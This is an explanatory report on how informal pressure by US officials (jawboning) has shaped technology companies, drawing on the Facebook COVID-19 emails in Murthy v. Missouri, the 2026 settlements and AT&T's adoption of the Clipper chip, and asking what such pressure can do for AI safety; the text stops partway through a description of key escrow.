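# How informal contact with senior US officials has shaped technology companies, and what it can do for AI safety

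## What informal engagement is and which powers stand behind it

Informal engagement is contact by which government officials and companies try to influence each other without a statute, rule, order or court case. It includes phone calls, private meetings, warning letters, public rebukes and White House pledges. The practice is older than the internet. In the 1970s Richard Wiley, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, pressed television networks to adopt a "Family Hour" suitable for minors. In later testimony, he described this as sharing a concern and making a suggestion. According to *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026), the networks quickly complied.

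Wiley's suggestion carried weight because his agency also renewed television stations' licences. A power like that is a formal lever, meaning one that legally binds a company, as a licence requirement, contract term, regulation or fine does. Most informal requests get some of their force from a formal lever, even when nobody mentions it.

Informal contact with senior officials matters a good deal for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. In October 2026 he created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI that takes its name from his administration's term for the technology. Its leaders soon warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility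 will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That same week the task force held its first official meeting and, according to the White House, discussed no new laws or rules. A company that received the warning had to work out for itself which power, if any, the government might use.

### Two directions of influence

American writers use the term "jawboning" for government pressure on a private party by persuasion or threat, without the use of a formal power. Testimony from the Hoover Institution (2025) to the Senate Commerce Committee cited the definition "to attempt to persuade or pressure by the force of one's position of authority". The official's position matters a lot, because the same sentence from a newspaper columnist would be an opinion. US courts let officials persuade a company but forbid them to coerce it into suppressing speech,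 though judges find this constitutional limit hard to apply.

Companies and advocates also try to influence officials. They lobby agencies, and a few have personal access, meaning they can make their case directly to a president, cabinet member or senior White House aide. Álvarez Ugarte treats lobbying and regulatory threats as two forms of the same problem because both are hidden from outsiders.

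Officials often press companies, and companies lobby officials, in the same meeting. On 3 December 2026, members of the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord with Trump, and together they set dates for outside auditors and board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House published the dates, but outsiders still cannot tell whether officials pushed for them or the companies offered them, perhaps to make a statute look unnecessary.

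### The offices and their powers

Hardly anyone on the White House staff can order a company to do anything. They can mostly only offer or threaten to influence how others in government use their power. The chief of staff controls much of what reaches the president and who sees him. The current chief, Susie Wiles, receives the task force's reports alongside Trump, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The National Security Council, which the national security adviser runs, brings departments to a common position on security questions. Science advisers supply analysis, and the task force has asked them for a report on AI risk that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The president's AI adviser, or "czar", speaks for him to the industry. David Sacks held that role before Jay Clayton, who combines it with his job as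 director of national intelligence.

The departments hold the powers themselves. The secretary of commerce oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models by agreement with their developers. CAISI cannot compel a developer to submit a model, but a developer that refuses is turning down an office whose secretary also oversees export licensing. The secretary of the treasury administers sanctions and chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, is a very large customer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can give binding directions to civilian federal agencies but mostly advises private companies.

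The authority of Clayton's new role was still unclear in October 2026, as Senator Mark Warner complained, but some of the task force's members already hold power through their other posts. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists as vice chairs Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also a member. Whatever the task force itself may do, Ferguson's agency can open an investigation and Hegseth's department can end a contract.

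Five formal levers give most requests to technology companies their weight.

| Lever | Who holds it | How it hurts a company | How it helps a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | BIS | A refusal, or a new licence requirement, closes a foreign market | An approval opens one |
| Procurement | Defense and other departments | A cancelled contract takes away revenue and may frighten other customers | A contract brings revenue and a reputation for reliability |
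| Investigations | FTC, Justice Department | Document demands, legal bills and possible penalties | Officials can close a case or settle it cheaply |
| Merger review | FTC and Justice on competition; the Treasury-led committee on foreign investment | Delay or a challenge can kill a deal | Quick clearance lets the deal close |
| Defense Production Act | The president, who delegates it to departments | The government can make a company put federal orders ahead of other customers | Loans and purchase commitments can pay for new capacity |

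BIS can also apply the first of these to one company by private letter, without publishing a rule.

Some of the levers work mainly as favours. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. The following month Trump signed an executive order whose stated policy was to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2026). The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concluded that federal leverage under the order rests on incentives and partnership rather than compulsion. That seems a fair reading of the order, but it understates the pressure companies experience, because a company that has come to depend on a government contract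 can lose it.

Other powers work mainly as threats. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen technology companies in August 2025 about their compliance with foreign laws. He warned that weakening encryption or censoring Americans to satisfy those laws might violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. He needed no new rule for this, because each recipient knew that the FTC enforces Section 5 and could open a case.

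### Regulation by threat

The law professor Tim Wu defends the use of letters like Ferguson's. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) argued that threats are sometimes the better way to regulate, though most legal scholars regard them as an abuse or as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process. His definition covers warning letters, official speeches, interpretations of the law and private meetings, but not plain studies or guidelines, and the official must give at least some warning that the agency may act. Álvarez Ugarte's broader definition covers any word or act by which an official with regulatory power implies a wish for different conduct, including studies and guidelines, because they can form part of a threatening pattern.

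Wu's case for threats depends on how mature the industry is. When a technology is new and the facts are still changing, he thought, an agency that writes a rule fixes bad guesses in law for a long time and then waits years for the courts to review it. An agency that does nothing lets the industry settle its habits without any public say. A threat is quick, and the agency can withdraw it if it proves mistaken. Wu found threats much harder to justify in a mature industry, where the facts are clearer. Frontier AI closely fits his description of a new industry.

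His main example came from the FCC. In a 2004 speech, its chairman, Michael Powell, told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", among them the freedom to use any application. No rule required this. The FCC then opened an investigation into Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month, the company signed a settlement in which it promised not to block such calls and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

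The fullest reply to Wu is *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito 2014), written at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Brito argued that an agency short of facts need not choose between making a rule and doing nothing. It can hold an inquiry, run workshops or use the emergency procedures that the law on rulemaking already provides. Wu's premise was that regulators may know too little about a fast-moving industry to write a good rule. Brito replied that they would then also know too little to make a good threat, and that a mistaken threat costs money too, because companies obey it. Wu's scheme also needs officials who represent the public well, and Brito saw little evidence that they would. He compared the method to a protection racket and warned that companies cannot plan around demands that no published rule limits.

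Brito's strongest evidence on whether a company can ignore a threat comes from the warning letters that the Food and Drug Administration sends to drug makers. In some cases the agency has advised government purchasers not to deal with the recipient until the matter is settled, and the federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs. A company that went to court instead faced the argument that the agency had taken no final action, so there was nothing yet to review.

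The Madison River case partly supports both men. Formal fact-finding was available, as Brito says, but it was slow. The FCC opened a formal inquiry into whether it could enforce such principles three years after Powell's speech, and it adopted a rule only in 2010. Also in 2010, a federal appeals court held that the FCC had lacked jurisdiction when it tried to enforce similar principles against Comcast, a far larger company. Powell had apparently used a threat to get something his agency could not have got by law at the time. Brito points out that this example, which Wu praised, fits poorly with Wu's own guidelines, which treat threats that evade explicit limits set by Congress as presumptively abusive.

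### When a company complies

Madison River had a good legal argument and gave in anyway, which is easier to understand as arithmetic. A company complies with a request when

*c* < *pL* + *g*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance, as the company perceives it, that refusal will bring formal action, *L* the loss from that action and *g* the gain from official goodwill.

In an invented example, compliance would cost a company $20 million, formal action would cost it $500 million, and officials' goodwill is worth nothing to it. If the company puts the chance of formal action at 5 per cent, refusing carries an expected loss of $25 million, so it complies. At 2 per cent the expected loss is $10 million, so it refuses. The tipping point is 4 per cent. If goodwill is instead worth $12 million, because the same officials control a licence the company wants, the expected loss from refusing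 at 2 per cent rises to $22 million and the company complies. An official with a weak threat and a favour to offer can therefore be as effective as one with a serious threat.

The official does not need a winning legal case, either. *L* includes legal bills, delay and nervous customers, which hurt a company even if it wins in court. Because *p* is a perception, officials can raise it by making an example of one company. Brito thought the other broadband companies took a lesson from Madison River's settlement.

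Some contact works through *c*, by ordinary persuasion and without any threat. If officials tell a company that foreign spies are using a flaw in its software, the company may discover that fixing it is in its own interest. In that case *c* is below zero, and the rest of the inequality hardly matters.

The condition is a simplification because it leaves out repeated requests and the behavior of competitors. A company that gives way once may expect to hear from the same official again, and one that refuses may build a reputation for being hard to pressure. A company also loses much less by delaying a product if every competitor delays too.

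### Four questions for each case

Any claim that informal contact made a company safer, or changed a president's mind, raises four questions. Did the contact take place? Did a decision or conduct change? Did the contact cause the change? Did the change last?

Public statements and leaks often show whether officials and executives met. Judging whether companies then changed their conduct takes more care, because a promise is easy to mistake for a change. The companies at the December 2026 meeting agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month. The first change in conduct would be hiring them, and the next would depend on how much the companies let the auditors see.

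Cause is the hardest of the four to establish, mainly because so much of the contact is private. Álvarez Ugarte counted 92 events from 2021 that a federal district court described in *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over government pressure on social media platforms. Of these, 51 were emails, 14 were meetings and two were calls, while only 23 were public announcements, speeches or similar acts. Outsiders would normally never have seen nearly three quarters of this contact, which came to light because a court ordered the parties to hand over documents. The count is better evidence of the channels used than of what the contact achieved. The judge chose which events to describe, critics say he misrepresented some of the exchanges, and a majority of the Supreme Court later found the record inadequate.

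Even a complete file of emails might not show whether contact with officials caused a company to change its conduct. The company may have already planned the change for commercial reasons, or made it because a rival did or because a bill was moving through Congress. The participants' accounts are unreliable, because officials like to claim credit, while executives may deny that anyone pushed them, or may loudly say they were pushed once a different party holds the White House. Platforms also practise what the legal scholar Daphne Keller calls "anticipatory obedience", guessing what officials want and doing it before anyone asks. A search for calls and meetings would miss that influence.

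A dated request followed by a specific change that the company had earlier refused to make is fairly strong evidence. So is a comparison with similar companies that officials did not contact, or an admission that embarrasses the person who makes it. A meeting followed some weeks later by a welcome announcement is weak evidence, and it is the most common kind.

Whether a change lasts depends on whether the calculation still favours it later. When an official leaves, or a new administration loses interest, *p* and *g* can suddenly fall to zero. Representative Lori Trahan made a similar point in October 2026, when she said the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A company that has already paid to build a testing team may keep it after the pressure stops, but a promise to hold back a product gets more expensive every month that competitors are selling theirs.

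## Private requests to platforms and the legal limit on pressure

The best-documented case of US officials privately pressing a technology company is the Biden White House's contact with Facebook about COVID-19 posts in 2021. Two states and five social media users sued over this and similar contact in *Missouri v. Biden*, the source of Álvarez Ugarte's count of emails and meetings. The case reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*, with a record of more than 26,000 pages. A House committee also obtained internal Facebook emails by subpoena, so outsiders can compare officials' requests with what Facebook employees told one another about them.

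The Supreme Court split over this record in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a majority of six, stressed how much Facebook had decided before the White House contacted it. Justice Alito, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, set out the emails at length to argue that officials had coerced the company. His selection is one-sided, but the messages are real, most can be dated, and Barrett quoted some of the same ones.

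### From an aide's email to a moderation policy

A platform can remove a post, show it to fewer people (demotion), attach a warning label or stop recommending the page it came from. Its employees write policies on when to do each of these, and moderators and software apply them to a huge number of posts. An official who gets a policy changed, rather than a single video taken down, affects everyone who posts on the subject.

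Much of the pressure on Facebook came from Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, and Andy Slavitt, a senior White House adviser on the COVID-19 response. In March 2021 the Washington Post reported that Facebook was studying whether posts that questioned the vaccines discouraged people from getting vaccinated. Flaherty promptly emailed the company under the subject line "You are hiding the ball". Slavitt complained that other platforms were more straightforward and said, without naming the options, that the White House had been "considering our options on what to do about it".

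Facebook replied apologetically. After a further conversation, it promised to slow the spread of posts that encouraged vaccine hesitancy. It also promised to remove groups, pages and accounts that disproportionately promoted sensational content about vaccine risks, although it acknowledged that users' stories about their own experiences were often true.

A complaint about one post could become an argument about policy. In April the White House noticed that a Tucker Carlson video questioning the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was among the week's most viewed vaccine posts. Facebook said it would demote the video, which did not qualify for removal under its policies. Flaherty asked how the video could possibly comply with those policies, and what rule Facebook used to choose between removal and demotion. He also reminded Facebook that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection", a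 reference to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In a phone call, he told the company that he was reporting on the problem to the president.

Facebook's staff sometimes argued back. When Slavitt objected to a fast-spreading meme that suggested the vaccines might cause harm, an executive told him that removing such content would be a significant incursion into free expression. The executive later described Slavitt as "outraged".

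Flaherty then sent Facebook's executives a brief by outside researchers that was influencing White House thinking. It recommended progressively harsher penalties for accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation, and making anti-vaccine material harder to find. Facebook declined to adopt some of the suggestions immediately, but it stepped up its monitoring and demoted a broader range of posts. On 26 May it announced that it would reduce the reach of all posts by users who repeatedly shared claims that fact-checkers had rejected, a rule that apparently came at least in part from the brief.

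By then the White House was also applying pressure in public. On 5 May the press secretary, Jen Psaki, called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and, in the same answer, mentioned that President Biden supported a "robust anti-trust program". On 15 July the surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on health misinformation, and Psaki told reporters that Facebook understood "what our asks are". The next day Biden said platforms were "killing people". A few days later his communications director said the White House was reviewing Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Only Congress could change that law, but Facebook depended on it heavily enough to worry.

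The company asked officials how to "get back to a good place" with the White House. In August it tightened its policies again.

### What Facebook might have done anyway

Facebook began acting against misinformation without prompting from the White House. It started checking and demoting misleading election claims in 2016, removing false health claims in 2018, and deleting posts about false COVID-19 cures as early as January 2020. The table lists its main policy changes of 2021 and the evidence Barrett and Alito cited about what caused them.

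| Change in 2021 | Evidence that officials caused it | Evidence that they did not |
|---|---|---|
| February: wider COVID-19 misinformation policy | Internal messages tied the removal of posts about a laboratory origin to pressure from the new administration | Facebook announced the wider policy before White House officials began communicating with it |
| March: removal of groups and accounts that pushed sensational vaccine content | Facebook made the promise while answering complaints from Flaherty and Slavitt | It had removed other vaccine misinformation for years |
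| By April: no recommendations of health groups | The White House had suggested ending recommendations for groups with a history of misinformation | Facebook replied a week later that it had already stopped recommending all health groups |
| May: more demotion and heavier penalties for repeat offenders | The forwarded brief had asked for heavier penalties, and an employee proposed a review because of "what is at stake" with the White House | Facebook turned down other suggestions at the time |
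| August: stronger demotion and wider limits on recommendations | Employees looked for moves that would show the White House they were responsive | Facebook already had policies of this type and its own reasons to enforce them |

The August change is the best evidence of influence, because Facebook's employees explained their reasons to one another at the time. They thought little of the White House's complaints. One called the administration's understanding of misinformation "completely unclear" and suspected that officials found it convenient to blame Facebook when the vaccination campaign was going badly. But the company expected growing acrimony if it explained its policies without changing them. An internal message mentioned "the bigger fish we have to fry with the Administration", such as a dispute over data transfers from Europe.

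In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down the legal mechanism that allowed companies to move personal data to the United States, and Facebook needed the White House to negotiate a replacement. None of the officials Alito quoted mentioned data transfers, but Facebook itself linked the issue to their requests. In terms of the compliance condition, Facebook was motivated more by official goodwill (*g*) than by fear of punishment (*pL*), and a search of the officials' emails for threats would not have revealed that motive.

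The February change is much harder to judge. Barrett used it to show that Facebook acted independently, since the company announced its wider policy before White House officials began communicating with it. But according to internal documents Alito cited, Facebook went that same month from demoting posts about a laboratory origin of the virus to removing them, "in response to" tense conversations with the new administration. A Facebook executive later explained that the company had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more". If both justices were describing the same change, Barrett's best example is weaker than it looks, though the conversations may have involved officials outside the group she was considering.

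Much of the other contact in the case was cooperative. In early 2020, Facebook asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable information to post. Platforms later asked the agency to check specific claims, and in November 2021 Facebook worked with it to add falsehoods about children's vaccines to the list of claims it would remove. The CDC clearly influenced this policy, but Facebook had asked for its expertise.

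These changes outlasted the contact, which is unusual for a concession under pressure. In June 2022 Facebook asked whether it could stop sending its regular reports on popular vaccine posts, and Flaherty asked it to continue while the government prepared to vaccinate children under five. By August, messages from the White House and the surgeon general about COVID-19 misinformation had "slowed to a trickle", in Barrett's words. Yet Facebook was still restricting posts under its COVID-19 policies in the spring of 2023, when Biden ended the national emergency and the White House disbanded its response team. Alito thought the old threats were still influencing Facebook, while Barrett thought the company was using its own judgment. The policies may also have lasted because keeping a policy takes little effort, while repealing one takes a decision that somebody has to defend.

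### Zuckerberg's letter and the government's defence

On 26 August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee. He said that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" his teams for months to censor some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. The officials expressed a lot of frustration when the company disagreed, according to passages that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) published. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Meta had not been more outspoken about it. PBS News' *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to ‘censor’ some COVID-19 content* reported his promise to push back if officials pressured the company again.

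Critics of the administration quickly used the letter. Representative Nancy Mace (2024) quoted it when she wrote to Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris. She demanded that all executive branch employees stop pressing platforms to censor content, and asked about any such campaigns still under way. She presented her request as a way to protect the coming election.

Zuckerberg also conceded in his letter that it was Meta's decision whether to remove content, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024). His supporters in Congress had less reason to repeat this. It is consistent with his claim that the White House pressured Meta, because a company under pressure still decides. But the letter is weaker evidence than the emails of 2021. He wrote it three years after the events, to a committee chair who was already campaigning against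 the Biden administration's conduct, an audience that the employees who wrote about bigger fish in 2021 did not have. He also had an obvious interest in blaming someone else for unpopular decisions.

The government had already defended the aides' conduct in court. By Alito's account, it argued that Flaherty, Slavitt and the others had asked for information and then criticised the platforms for failing to keep their own commitments. Its lawyers called the references to consequences "fleeting and general", and argued that a president's senior aides are entitled to speak out on a matter as urgent as a pandemic. They also pointed out that Facebook sometimes refused the aides' requests.

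Alito answered part of this well by pointing out that an aide who emails a company in private is not using the president's public platform to persuade citizens, who never see the message. His answer on Facebook's refusals is weaker. A company can, as he says, refuse some requests and still give in to others out of fear, but the refusals show that Facebook had some room to resist and that the White House often got a demotion where it wanted a removal.

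### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment limits what government may do to speech, but private companies can generally publish or remove what they like. Officials may therefore try to use a company to suppress speech that they could not lawfully suppress themselves. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that government may not coerce or intimidate an intermediary into suppressing someone else's speech. A Rhode Island commission had pressed book distributors to stop selling titles it considered unsuitable for young people. Its notices were polite in form, but the Court found that they were "phrased virtually as orders" and came with thinly veiled threats.

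In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same rule to a state insurance regulator. She had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be "less interested" in punishing its regulatory infractions if it stopped doing business with the NRA. The Court held that officials may try forcefully to persuade but may not use state power to punish or suppress views they dislike. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, it considered the official's authority, the nature of the statements and how the recipient reacted.

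Vullo's alleged offer was easy to classify, because a single official with the power to act said what she wanted and what she would do in return. The White House messages were vaguer and came from several people over many months. Alito thought all three considerations still pointed to coercion. The aides spoke for a president who could influence antitrust enforcement and the European negotiations, their questions read like demands, and Facebook responded with promises and new policies. A defender of the White House would reply that Slavitt never said what his options were, that Psaki's remark about antitrust was one sentence in a press briefing, and that governments are allowed to complain.

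The recipient's reaction is an awkward test of coercion, because a company may comply for reasons the official never raised, such as Facebook's concern about data transfers. It would be strange for a court to treat an aide's lawful complaint as coercion because the company privately hoped for help with something else. But an official with enough power hardly needs to make a threat, so a test based only on threatening words would favour the most powerful officials.

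The rule also protects only speech, so it applies much less when an official asks a company to fix a security flaw or delay a product for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions.

### What *Murthy* decided and left open

The lower courts had found the conduct in *Murthy* probably unconstitutional. In July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in Louisiana, ordered officials at the White House and several agencies to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals narrowed his order but upheld much of it, concluding that the White House, the surgeon general's office and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had probably coerced platforms. In its view, the CDC and CISA had "significantly encouraged" platforms without coercing them, which was also enough to make the government responsible.

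The Supreme Court reversed on 26 June 2024 because none of the plaintiffs had standing, which is the right to bring a claim in federal court. A plaintiff who wants an order against future conduct must show that the defendant is likely to cause an injury and that the order would probably prevent it. These plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of the actions of an official they had sued.

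Barrett's main objection was that neither lower court had specifically found that an official's message led a platform to restrict a particular post. The plaintiffs often could not match a restriction to an official's message to the same platform, about the same subject, at the relevant time. Three doctors complained about restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on White House messages to Facebook, and the record contained no evidence that White House officials had ever contacted LinkedIn. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, complained about a post by his brother that Twitter had removed under its rules on intimate images.

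Jill Hines, a Louisiana campaigner against mask and vaccine mandates, came closest to tracing a platform's restrictions to the government. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after the White House had suggested that it stop recommending certain groups. But deleting a group goes further than not recommending it, and Facebook had begun to reduce the reach of her pages in October 2020, under the previous president. Justice Barrett accepted that Hines might just be able to trace a past restriction to the government. Hines still lost, because the pressure had largely ended before she sued in August 2022. An order against officials would not have helped her much either, because Facebook could keep enforcing its policies regardless.

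Barrett also criticised the evidence behind the original order. Doughty had written that Twitter created a streamlined process for censorship requests after the White House bombarded it with them. But the documents he cited concerned an account that impersonated Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told an official about a portal for reporting such accounts.

Alito thought the majority demanded too much. In an earlier case about adding a citizenship question to the census, the Court had let states sue because some households would predictably fail to respond, even though nobody could identify which ones. He argued that Facebook's reaction to months of White House pressure was just as predictable. Barrett replied that the census evidence had isolated the effect of the question, whereas Facebook had begun restricting posts like Hines's before the White House became involved.

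Barrett's approach is the sounder way to establish cause, but its demands are very hard for an ordinary user to meet. A user whose post disappears does not know whether an official complained about it, and can hardly match dates and messages without first persuading a judge to order disclosure. The company has the messages and would have a much easier case, but it may not want to sue officials whose goodwill it needs. Alito warned that officials would learn from the decision that a coercive campaign "may get by" if they carry it out with enough sophistication.

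The Supreme Court did not decide in *Murthy* whether the White House had acted lawfully. Barrett declined to say whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test for government responsibility, so it remains unclear whether heavy encouragement without a threat can break the law. She also noted that the plaintiffs sought only an order about the future. If they had sought compensation, she wrote, the deciding question would have been what caused their past restrictions.

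### The settlements of 2026

The case went back to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to seek more documents on standing. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that accused the previous administration of having "trampled free speech rights". One of the plaintiffs, Jayanta Bhattacharya, later became director of the National Institutes of Health, and another, Martin Kulldorff, took a role in its parent department. Both withdrew from the case.

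The remaining parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026. Doughty accepted it that week, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and from directing or vetoing the platforms' moderation decisions. The agreement lasts ten years.

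It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts and does not bind the FBI or the White House, where Flaherty and Slavitt worked. Before going to court, a plaintiff must give the agency at least 15 business days to investigate and fix a violation. The judge can then only order the agency to remove or retract the offending statement. Agencies may still give platforms information and tell them that a post is wrong, as long as they do not add a threat.

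In the decree that settled *Missouri v. Biden*, the parties agreed that nobody should treat it as an admission or as evidence that the allegations were true. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) nevertheless announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. Schmitt had brought the lawsuit as Missouri's attorney general.

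DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, argued that the government had wanted to lose. A defendant normally bargains hard because it disputes the claims, but here the Justice Department agreed with the plaintiffs about its predecessors, and both sides gained a court-approved document they could quote. Her description of the decree as a contract between parties who agreed with each other seems right, but she slightly overstated its permissiveness when she said it left the three agencies free to do what they had actually done. The Fifth Circuit had found that the surgeon general's office probably coerced platforms, and the Supreme Court never ruled on that question.

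The Department of Justice also settled a related suit, *Children's Health Defense v. Biden*, alongside *Missouri v. Biden* (Department of Justice, 2026). In announcing the two settlements, it cited a finding by the Louisiana court that government actors had "likely" caused platforms to remove certain plaintiffs, though this was not a final judgment. In May it also settled *Berenson v. Biden*, an appeal pending in another circuit (Department of Justice, 2026).

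In April the government settled a lawsuit that the Daily Wire, a conservative news outlet, and others had brought against the State Department. According to DiResta, the agreement bars the department from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or downgrade Americans' protected speech and requires yearly compliance letters until 2036. The plaintiffs had argued that because the department supported two companies' work on foreign propaganda, it was responsible for the low ratings those companies gave American outlets. No court tested that argument. None of these settlements defines how much private pressure from an official is too much.

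### The same channel under different presidents

The lawsuits named Biden, but some of the contact began during Trump's first term. Before the 2020 election, the FBI met with platforms and warned them that Russia might steal and leak documents. Some companies then changed their policies to ban hacked material. A month before the vote, several platforms suppressed a news report about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, because they believed the material came from such an operation. The attorney general of Missouri later described the 2026 settlement as an acknowledgement that the Biden administration had censored posts about the laptop and the 2020 election. DiResta pointed out that those events happened before Biden took office.

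The second Trump administration condemned its predecessor's methods but kept some of them. In *A Lawsuit Settlement Highlights Trump's Hypocrisy on Government Meddling With Social Media*, Sullum (2026) argued that the administration was still asserting authority over online speech. The letters that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson sent to technology companies in August 2025 fit this description. Ferguson wanted companies to remove less content and Flaherty had wanted them to remove more, but both wrote to companies that had good reason to fear the government. Unlike Slavitt, Ferguson also named the law he might enforce. The 2026 decree does not cover the FTC.

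A company that expects the parties to alternate in power may decide to give each administration what it wants. Zuckerberg seems to have seen the risk in this. After Facebook reversed its ban on posts about a laboratory origin for COVID-19, he wrote that when the company compromises its standards under pressure from an administration "in either direction, we'll often regret it later".

### Speed and secrecy

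Informal contact is easiest to justify when the government knows something that a platform needs to know. A health agency may know which rumours about a new vaccine are false, and the FBI may know that a foreign intelligence service runs a set of accounts. A formal rule would come months too late and would be a poor way to pass on such facts. In *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the privacy group EPIC welcomed the ruling because officials could again share information about misinformation campaigns that threaten public health and elections. The media policy group Free Press took a similar view in *Supreme Court Ruling on Social Media Affirms the First Amendment* and described protecting the public from online misinformation as part of the government's job.

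The same speed lets mistakes spread easily. Facebook removed posts about a laboratory origin of COVID-19 and later reversed the policy; Alito noted that the FBI and the Department of Energy have since favoured the theory. Broad policies can also block people they weren't aimed at. According to Cowboy State Daily, a court order in the case said Facebook's strict algorithms had blocked public health messages from Wyoming's health department.

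An agency making a formal rule normally has to publish a proposal, give reasons and face legal challenges. A user who loses her audience because an aide emailed Facebook has none of these protections. Facebook may tell her that she broke its policy, but she will not learn that the White House asked for the policy, and no official has to justify the request to her. She can appeal to Facebook, but it has already decided to give the White House at least part of what it wants. Even with court-ordered disclosure, Hines could plausibly connect only one or two of her restrictions to officials' messages.

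CISA, one of the agencies in the case, found a partial remedy. Until mid-2022, it forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation to platforms, typically with a statement that it would take no action, favourable or unfavourable, based on what the company did with them. This came close to separating the information from the threat, though it did not create a public record or give users a way to appeal. The statement was believable because CISA had little power over platforms. The same promise would have been hard to believe from Flaherty, because he worked for the president, who can influence almost every agency that a platform has reason to fear.

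## Voluntary cooperation on cybersecurity and surveillance

Officials also ask technology companies to change their products. The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to these requests, and a company may have its own security reasons to agree. In a well-documented early example, the government persuaded AT&T to build the Clipper chip into a telephone device so that investigators could listen to encrypted calls.

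### How the government persuaded AT&T

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. The company could legally sell it in the United States, but American law classed encryption products as munitions, so exporting one required a State Department licence. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the dispute began, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government made clear it would never license strong encryption it could not break.

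The government worried that criminals would use the TSD-3600 to defeat wiretaps. In November 1992 the attorney general, William Barr, recused himself from the matter and put the FBI's director, William Sessions, in charge of dealing with AT&T. The following February Sessions (1993) sent a briefing to George Tenet, who handled intelligence programmes at the National Security Council. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had developed a chip with stronger encryption that still let investigators decrypt calls. Sessions expected the government to buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices for about $9 million, probably out of assets the Justice Department had seized. The devices would also be useful to the FBI because they cost about half as much as the secure telephones it was already buying.

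On 16 April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the Clipper chip as part of a "voluntary program" with industry. The same day AT&T (1993) announced that it would use the chip in all its secure telephones except those designed for classified government work. AT&T also recalled the original model, which soon disappeared from the market.

This is unusually good evidence that informal contact changed a product. AT&T had a finished design, officials asked for a different one, and the FBI's briefing came two months before the company's announcement. Blaze describes the promised purchases as the incentive for AT&T's cooperation. The export rules probably helped too, since officials were offering a kind of strong encryption that companies might be allowed to sell abroad.

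### How key escrow worked

Putting something in escrow means leaving it with a third party who releases it only under agreed conditions. Each Clipper chip contained a permanent secret number called its unit key. The government split a copy of each key in two and gave one part to the Treasury and the other to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency.

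For every call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip then had to send a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), which the receiving chip used to test whether the block was genuine. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all the chips shared.

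An investigator with a court order could then decrypt a call in four steps:

1. Intercept the call and open the access field with the family key, which reveals the serial number.
2. Send the serial number and proof of legal authority to the two agencies, which each return their part of the unit key.
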